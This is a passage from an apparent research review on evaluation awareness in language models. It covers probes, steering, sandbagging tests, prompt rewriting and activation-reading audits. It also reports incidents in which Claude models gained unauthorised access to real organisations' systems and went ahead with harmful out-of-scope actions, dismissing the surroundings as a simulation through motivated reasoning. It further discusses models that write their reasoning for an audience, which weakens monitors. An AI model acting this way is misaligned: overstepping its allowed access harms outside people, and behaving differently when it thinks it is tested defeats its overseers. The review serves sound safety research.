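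But the rewriting only added the same text to every prompt. A linear word-count classifier adds up a weight for each word, so the extra text would change every prompt's score by the same amount. The ranking, and therefore the AUROC of 0.993, would stay the same, so a classifier with no representation of context would also pass this test.

A real paraphrase would be a harder test. Nayan and colleagues created a version in which another model chose the best of three neutral paraphrases, and it significantly reduced answer accuracy for 13 of 36 models. The published probe scores don't include that version. Even if they did, a probe could still score well by recognising the topic or the kind of source, because a good paraphrase preserves meaning. A multiple-choice question about an AI's situation would still be one after paraphrasing, and so would a request for help with a message.

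Researchers could check this by training the word-count classifier on the original prompts and testing it on the paraphrases. If the classifier also kept a high AUROC, the probe's high AUROC on the paraphrases would not be evidence that it detects anything beyond wording. If the classifier failed while the probe succeeded, researchers could rule out specific words as the explanation, but not topic. To rule out topic, they would need tests and real requests about the same subjects, with each type drawn from several sources.

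### What remains of the scaling claims

The scaling result of Chaudhary and colleagues remained after the only correction Noël could apply. Larger models often have more layers, which gives them more chances of a high score by luck. The score expected from luck alone was typically 30% of the published value, but it barely increased with model size. Subtracting it lowered the correlation between score and size only from 0.600 to 0.561. The sign-flip control would be a stronger test, but it requires running all 15 models again. The trend also comes from one set of contrast questions, so it may not hold for other wordings.

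Leaving out Qwen was a questionable way to deal with its unusual scores. If small Qwen models scored highly because they had seen the benchmark, they should score highly under every framing. In the 36-pair experiment, the smaller models outscored the larger ones in half the pairs. Manek also looked for signs of memorisation and found none, though the models may still have seen other writing about AI tests.

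Noël judges that the data can't establish Manek's depth shift. AUROC is often nearly equal across many layers, so small changes in the SAD prompts can move the best layer a long way, typically across 26% of the network and in one case across 83%. The best layer in Qwen 2.5 moves even further, by about 95% of the network between the 3-billion and 14-billion-parameter models, so Noël's verdict may be slightly too strong. But if AUROC has two nearly equal peaks, one in an early layer and one in a late layer, a trivial difference in score could produce a jump that large. Reporting how often each layer is best would show whether this happened.

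Two studies disagree about whether scores rise or fall with model size, but the models may not be the reason. Noël points out that both published correlations lie within the range that the 36 framing pairs produced. This is weak support because that range, −0.99 to +0.94, would include almost any result. The two studies also used different models. Two of the score files released with the studies appear to have their layers and prompts swapped, and the sign of a published trend depends on which arrangement is correct.

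The strongest objection to the framing experiment is to its framings. One author wrote them to be varied, and a more uniform set would have produced smaller differences. They also differ in more than wording, since one deployment framing stresses privacy and another stresses a job in progress. Kishore warns that a prompt that changes what the rater should assess is a different instrument, not another version of the same one. By that standard, some of the 36 pairs may measure a response to surveillance or to agentic work instead of awareness of a test. A narrower definition of evaluation awareness would exclude such pairs, but the published method doesn't provide one.

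## From a decodable test signal to behaviour

A probe that reliably separates tests from real use doesn't show whether the model acts on the distinction. To find out, safety testers can examine the model's statements about its setting, what changes when they alter the signal or the cues behind it, and what the model does when it mistakes a test for real use or real use for a test.

All of this evidence can mislead. A model can act on a suspicion it never states, or mention one that doesn't affect its choices. Changing a prompt to make it look less like a test often changes the task as well.

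### What models say about being tested

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compares probes with models' own words in six open models from four families, with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The researchers built contrast directions from 16 matched pairs of prompts, then scored 100 prompts from WildChat and 100 from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. Every model's direction had an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer.

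The matched pairs keep style and topic out of the direction, but the researchers acknowledge that WildChat and MASK, the datasets used to evaluate it, differ in both. A direction that responded to pressure to lie could also score well without detecting whether the model is being tested. The directions did beat random ones, but Noël found that directions without consistent content can also separate two datasets that differ in many ways.

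The results also varied by layer. In the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below chance at several layers. In Nemotron, the largest model, it was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to chance after that. Early layers have combined little information from across the prompt, so a signal that appears only there is more likely to reflect surface features than a judgement about the setting.

To measure stated awareness, the researchers collected three responses to each of 1,000 MASK prompts. Another model, GPT-5.4, rated each response from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its strategy to being tested). At least 93.9% of every model's responses scored 0. The rank correlation between the probe's score and this rating was below 0.19 for every model and layer. Differences between datasets could affect the AUROC but not this correlation, because all the prompts here came from MASK.

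The 0.19 is less damning than it sounds, because a rare event limits how high the correlation can go. If a share *p* of responses show awareness and the rest don't, then even a probe that ranked them perfectly would reach only

maximum rank correlation = √(3*p*(1 − *p*)).

For Olmo3-32B, where 6.1% of responses showed some awareness, the limit is about 0.41. For Nemotron, where only 0.17% did, it is 0.07. (This treats each response separately and all non-zero ratings as equal, which is nearly true of the data.)

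Random directions are subject to the same limit, so they are a better comparison. In four of the six models, the probe's highest correlation was below the highest from random directions. That baseline is hard to beat because it is the best of ten sets of random draws. Still, for most of these models, the probe gives little indication of which prompts will lead the model to mention a test.

### How training changes stated awareness

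The developers of Olmo published copies of the model from several stages of training, so the researchers could see when awareness appeared. The base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and a last stage on written reasoning. The table gives the share of responses rated above 0:

| Stage | Olmo3-7B | Olmo3-32B |
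|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Preference training | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Reasoning | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The probes could already separate the two datasets in the base models. They improved after supervised fine-tuning and changed little after that. The probes' direction also stayed almost fixed after supervised fine-tuning, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between stages. Between the base model and later stages, the similarity was 0.72 (7B) and 0.83 (32B).

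Stated awareness clearly rises after the base stage, but the reason is less certain. Fine-tuning teaches a model to respond as an assistant, and an assistant has more opportunity to comment on a request than a model that only continues the text. The reasoning version also writes out its thoughts, which gives it more chances to mention a test.

### Steering what a model says and does

The same researchers then added the direction to the activations of four of the models. Pushing towards "evaluation" raised the average rating by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B the effect was irregular, and some settings produced empty responses. Pushing the other way did not consistently lower the ratings, which were already close to zero.

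These effects grew at every stage of Olmo's training, as the paper's abstract describes, but only in the 7-billion-parameter model. In the 32-billion-parameter model, steering had its largest effect on the base version. The effect shrank after fine-tuning and partly recovered in the reasoning version.

Steering can therefore make some models talk about being tested. But at the highest strength, the added vector is as long as a typical activation, and the reported changes are relative to no steering. A random vector of equal length would be a fairer comparison, because in the 37-model study random vectors also changed how often a model called a chat an evaluation. The experiment measured only what the models said, not whether they became more honest or more careful.

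One way to find out whether steering can change behaviour is to use a model already known to behave differently in tests. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained one in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. They first trained the model on documents stating that it adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) to Python code during tests but not in real use. The documents also described a cue that always meant a test. They then trained the model further, rewarding type hints in test settings.

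The finished model wrote type hints more often in tests than in deployment. Steering towards "deployment" made it act as if it were deployed, even when the cue was present. Hua and colleagues built the steering vector from the model as it was before this training, so the vector could not have encoded the type-hint habit.

This is a positive control, like the shortcut that Mussabayeva and colleagues built into their EEG data. If a model acts on a belief that it is being tested, steering can reveal that. The result doesn't show how often ordinary models behave this way, and behaviour learned from explicit documents may be easier to switch off than behaviour that arose another way.

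An independent researcher ran a similar test on **sandbagging** (deliberate underperformance) and found no effect. The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and wrote each question in four versions, combining test or deployment wording with benchmark or natural format. Within each format, the test and deployment versions differed only by a short phrase, so neither format nor source could distinguish them. The resulting direction separated test from deployment versions with an AUROC of about 0.81 on new wordings in matched formats, compared with about 0.64 for random directions and surface features.

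The layer that did best on familiar wordings had an AUROC of 0.99 on them but only 0.635 on new ones. A researcher who chose a layer by the first score would have picked one that had mostly learned the particular phrases.

Steering at a layer that did generalise moved the sandbagging model's accuracy by 1.8 percentage points across the full range of strengths. The researcher had set 5 points in advance as the smallest meaningful effect, and random directions often produced changes at least as large as the one observed. The direction also failed to predict which questions the model would deliberately get wrong (AUROC 0.54).

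This negative result is well controlled but narrow. The steering was weak enough that it barely changed the model's responses to harmless prompts. As in the sandbagging test by Nguyen and colleagues, the prompt itself induced the underperformance. The two methods for deciding which questions the model had sandbagged agreed on only 54% of the questions, so no probe could have matched both well.

### Rewriting prompts to look like real use

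Researchers can't steer a model whose activations they can't access, but they can change its prompts. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, started with 371 role-playing scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. Another model wrote seven more natural versions of each scenario. The researchers kept the version that a contrast direction from Nguyen and colleagues scored as most like deployment, then compared six models' responses to the original and the rewrite. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

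| Model | Honest | Deceptive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +16.7 | −39.1 | +22.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +13.2 | −35.6 | +22.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | +31.5 | −29.1 | −2.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.1 | −23.5 | +18.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +7.8 | −22.6 | +14.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +1.4 | −2.7 | +1.4 |

These changes are large, and they are the opposite of the usual worry, that models behave well only when someone is testing them. Xiong and colleagues attribute them to evaluation awareness, but the example they print suggests a simpler cause. In the original, the model plays an employee who wants to spread rumours about a colleague, and must answer a question in character. In the rewrite, a user describes the same rivalry and asks for advice on what to say. A deceptive answer to the original fits the role, whereas the rewrite asks the model to help a real person deceive someone. A model could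 respond differently to these two requests without representing whether either was a test.

The probe scores don't support the researchers' explanation well either. The share of prompts scoring above the "deployment" threshold rose only from 14.8% to 26.4% after rewriting, so the probe still classified nearly three quarters of the rewrites as tests. Xiong and colleagues report that behaviour changed more where the probe score rose more, but a rewrite that departs further from the original will tend to change both the score and the behaviour.

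Researchers could get a better control from the seven candidates by comparing the highest-scoring rewrite of each scenario with the lowest-scoring one. Both would have been through the same rewriting, and often both would be requests for advice. If the models still behaved differently on the two, the difference would be harder to attribute to the change of task.

### Reading unspoken awareness

If a model suspects a test without mentioning it, researchers have to look for the suspicion in its activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that Anthropic has used to audit its models before release. It translates activations into text with two copies of the model under study:

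1. The **verbaliser** receives one activation vector, *h*, and writes a short description, *z*.
2. The **reconstructor** receives only *z* and produces a vector, *r*(*z*), that should match *h*.
3. Training adjusts both to reduce the average of |*h* − *r*(*z*)|², the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction.

A description that leaves out important information makes the vector harder to rebuild, so training favours informative descriptions. The trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The descriptions still contain false statements, such as quotations that never appeared in the text. Statements about broad themes are more reliable than those about details, and a statement is also more reliable if it recurs across neighbouring tokens.

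To look for evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers sampled 50 random tokens from each response and had another model check the descriptions for those tokens for signs that Claude believed it was in a test. They flagged a response if at least one description showed such signs. In ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged two of 50 responses, both from conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where Claude never mentioned a test.

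A response is flagged if even one of its 50 descriptions indicates awareness of a test, so the percentages don't measure how strongly Claude believed it was in one, and the researchers don't present them that way. A false alarm rate of only 1% per description would flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%, of responses. The rate of false alarms is also uncertain, since two out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation only slightly above 5% can't be distinguished from ordinary use. The method can also miss awareness, as it did in a scenario that tempts Claude to blackmail an engineer, where it found less awareness than Claude openly stated because 50 tokens cover little of a long response.

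The researchers tried to count awareness of being tested separately from recognition of a task's format. Their grader was supposed to ignore descriptions that mention only a task's format or subject, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 examples. But the distinction is fine. On one science benchmark, "GPQA-style question" counts as awareness, while "Indian chemistry exam format" does not. The first description names a source, and recognising a well-known benchmark is good evidence of being in a test, but that ability may not help a model recognise an unfamiliar test.

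The verbaliser also has the model's general knowledge, so it could infer "benchmark" from an activation that encodes only that a question has lettered options. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this is less likely than when researchers ask a model about a whole transcript, because the verbaliser sees a single vector.

They also tested whether the readings moved when Claude's belief should have changed. Rewriting prompts from 11 evaluations to look more realistic lowered the readings or left them unchanged, though some differences were within noise. In the printed example, a chemistry exam question becomes a message from someone who has just made the compound in a laboratory. This changes the format but keeps the chemistry, so a signal for exam format would also have fallen. Steering Claude towards a belief that it was being tested raised the readings on all six evaluations they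 tried, and steering away lowered them, which shows that the verbaliser can detect the signal when steering adds it.

None of these checks measured whether Claude behaved differently, but an experiment on rewards did. Claude usually gives an odd number when a user asks for one. When the system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the verbaliser's description to say that even numbers brought a penalty, turned the edit into a steering vector and added it at one token. This made Claude give odd numbers more often, with a larger effect than a random vector had. The information about the reward therefore influenced its answer. Applying the same kind of edit to a belief about being tested would directly test whether evaluation awareness affects behaviour.

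### Frontier models in late 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI is concerned about oversight because developers often use one model to watch another by reading its actions and written reasoning, and this works less well if the watched model writes its reasoning for an audience.

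The 96% figure shows that the model readily raises the possibility of a test, but not that it can distinguish tests from real use. A model that raised the possibility just as often in real conversations would have the same figure. To measure discrimination, testers also need the rate on matched prompts from real use. Saying that a conversation might be a test is also a weaker sign than concluding that it is one.

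In its assessment of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also examined whether awareness of being tested affected a decision. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes the procedure. An investigator model with tools for reading activations examines each audit transcript, and a judge model then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

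According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, because a judge can suggest a connection when awareness and a choice appear together, but only a comparison can show that the model would otherwise have chosen differently.

Anthropic made a comparison of this kind by suppressing a Claude model's representations of evaluation awareness. This increased deceptive behaviour, and by more than it did in recent earlier models. The result is more direct evidence than any audit score that these representations affect behaviour, provided that random disturbances of the same size don't have the same effect.

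How often a model says it is being tested is an unreliable measure for comparing how often different models suspect it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model states its awareness of being tested significantly more often than its predecessors, while the card for Claude Mythos 5 says that model's awareness is significant but not always stated. A fall in stated awareness could therefore mean that a model suspects tests less often or that it mentions its suspicions less often.

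### When a model is wrong about its setting

In 2026, several Claude models mistakenly treated the real world as a test, whereas testers usually worry that a model will recognise a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

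The models had wrong information about where their input came from and kept relying on it after seeing evidence against it. According to Anthropic, they discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned but found no attempt to conceal anything. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

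Anthropic's view of the cause changed over the summer. Its first account, in July, covered three of the incidents and called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were doing what the test asked under a false belief. But that account also included runs in which a model recognised a system as real and continued, assuming this was part of the challenge. By the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) listed two alignment problems alongside the security failure: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task.

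Trusting the prompt was reasonable at first. Suppose the prompt made a simulation 99 times as likely as a real system. If the model then found something 1,000 times as likely on a real system as in a simulation, the odds would become about ten to one that the system was real. But cybersecurity tests often include realistic details, which weakens such evidence. If the finding were only five times as likely on a real system, the chance of a real system would still be about 5%.

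Even a 5% chance of harming real people may be enough reason for a model to stop, so a model can sensibly estimate whether it is being tested and still act wrongly. Anthropic's published principles for Claude, which cheema quotes, call it "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". To judge a model by that standard, testers need to know how it acts when it is unsure, as well as whether it can tell a test from real use.

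A separate incident at AISI makes it doubtful that false beliefs were the whole explanation. The testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

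Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. Its conclusion was correct in the recreation, but the same argument would have been just as persuasive if the people had been real. A classifier can similarly identify the right disease by recognising the hospital.

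Mythos 5 also frequently went ahead in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. If it had acted because it believed nobody was real, it should have held back in those cases. The belief may instead have served to justify what the model was already going to do. This fits the motivated reasoning that Anthropic identified. It also fits the Mythos 5 system card, which reports signs in the activations that the model represents its reckless actions as crossing a line. The contradiction doesn't prove that the model knowingly harmed anyone, because a direct question may bring out a judgement it had not made while it was working.

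Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. They recommend that testers count harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. Otherwise, mentioning a simulation would be enough to excuse any failure.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation. Better scores on the same scenarios can't settle this, because either cause would produce them.

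Neither the four incidents nor AISI's original one had a control group. Nobody ran the same models on the same tasks with a truthful description of the setting, so the records can't show how much the false assurance mattered. Testers could find out in an isolated environment by crossing what the prompt claims with what the surroundings suggest:

| | Surroundings look simulated | Surroundings look real |
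|---|---|---|
| **Prompt describes a simulation** | No conflict | The situation in the four incidents |
| **Prompt describes a real system** | A false claim in the other direction | No conflict |

If the model's actions changed only with the prompt's claim, the model would be relying on that claim and ignoring its surroundings. If the surroundings changed what it said about its setting but not what it did, its stated belief would not be controlling its actions. All four versions would still be tests, though, and a model that suspected this throughout could behave well in every one. The testers would therefore also need to measure its suspicion in each version and check that it differed between them.
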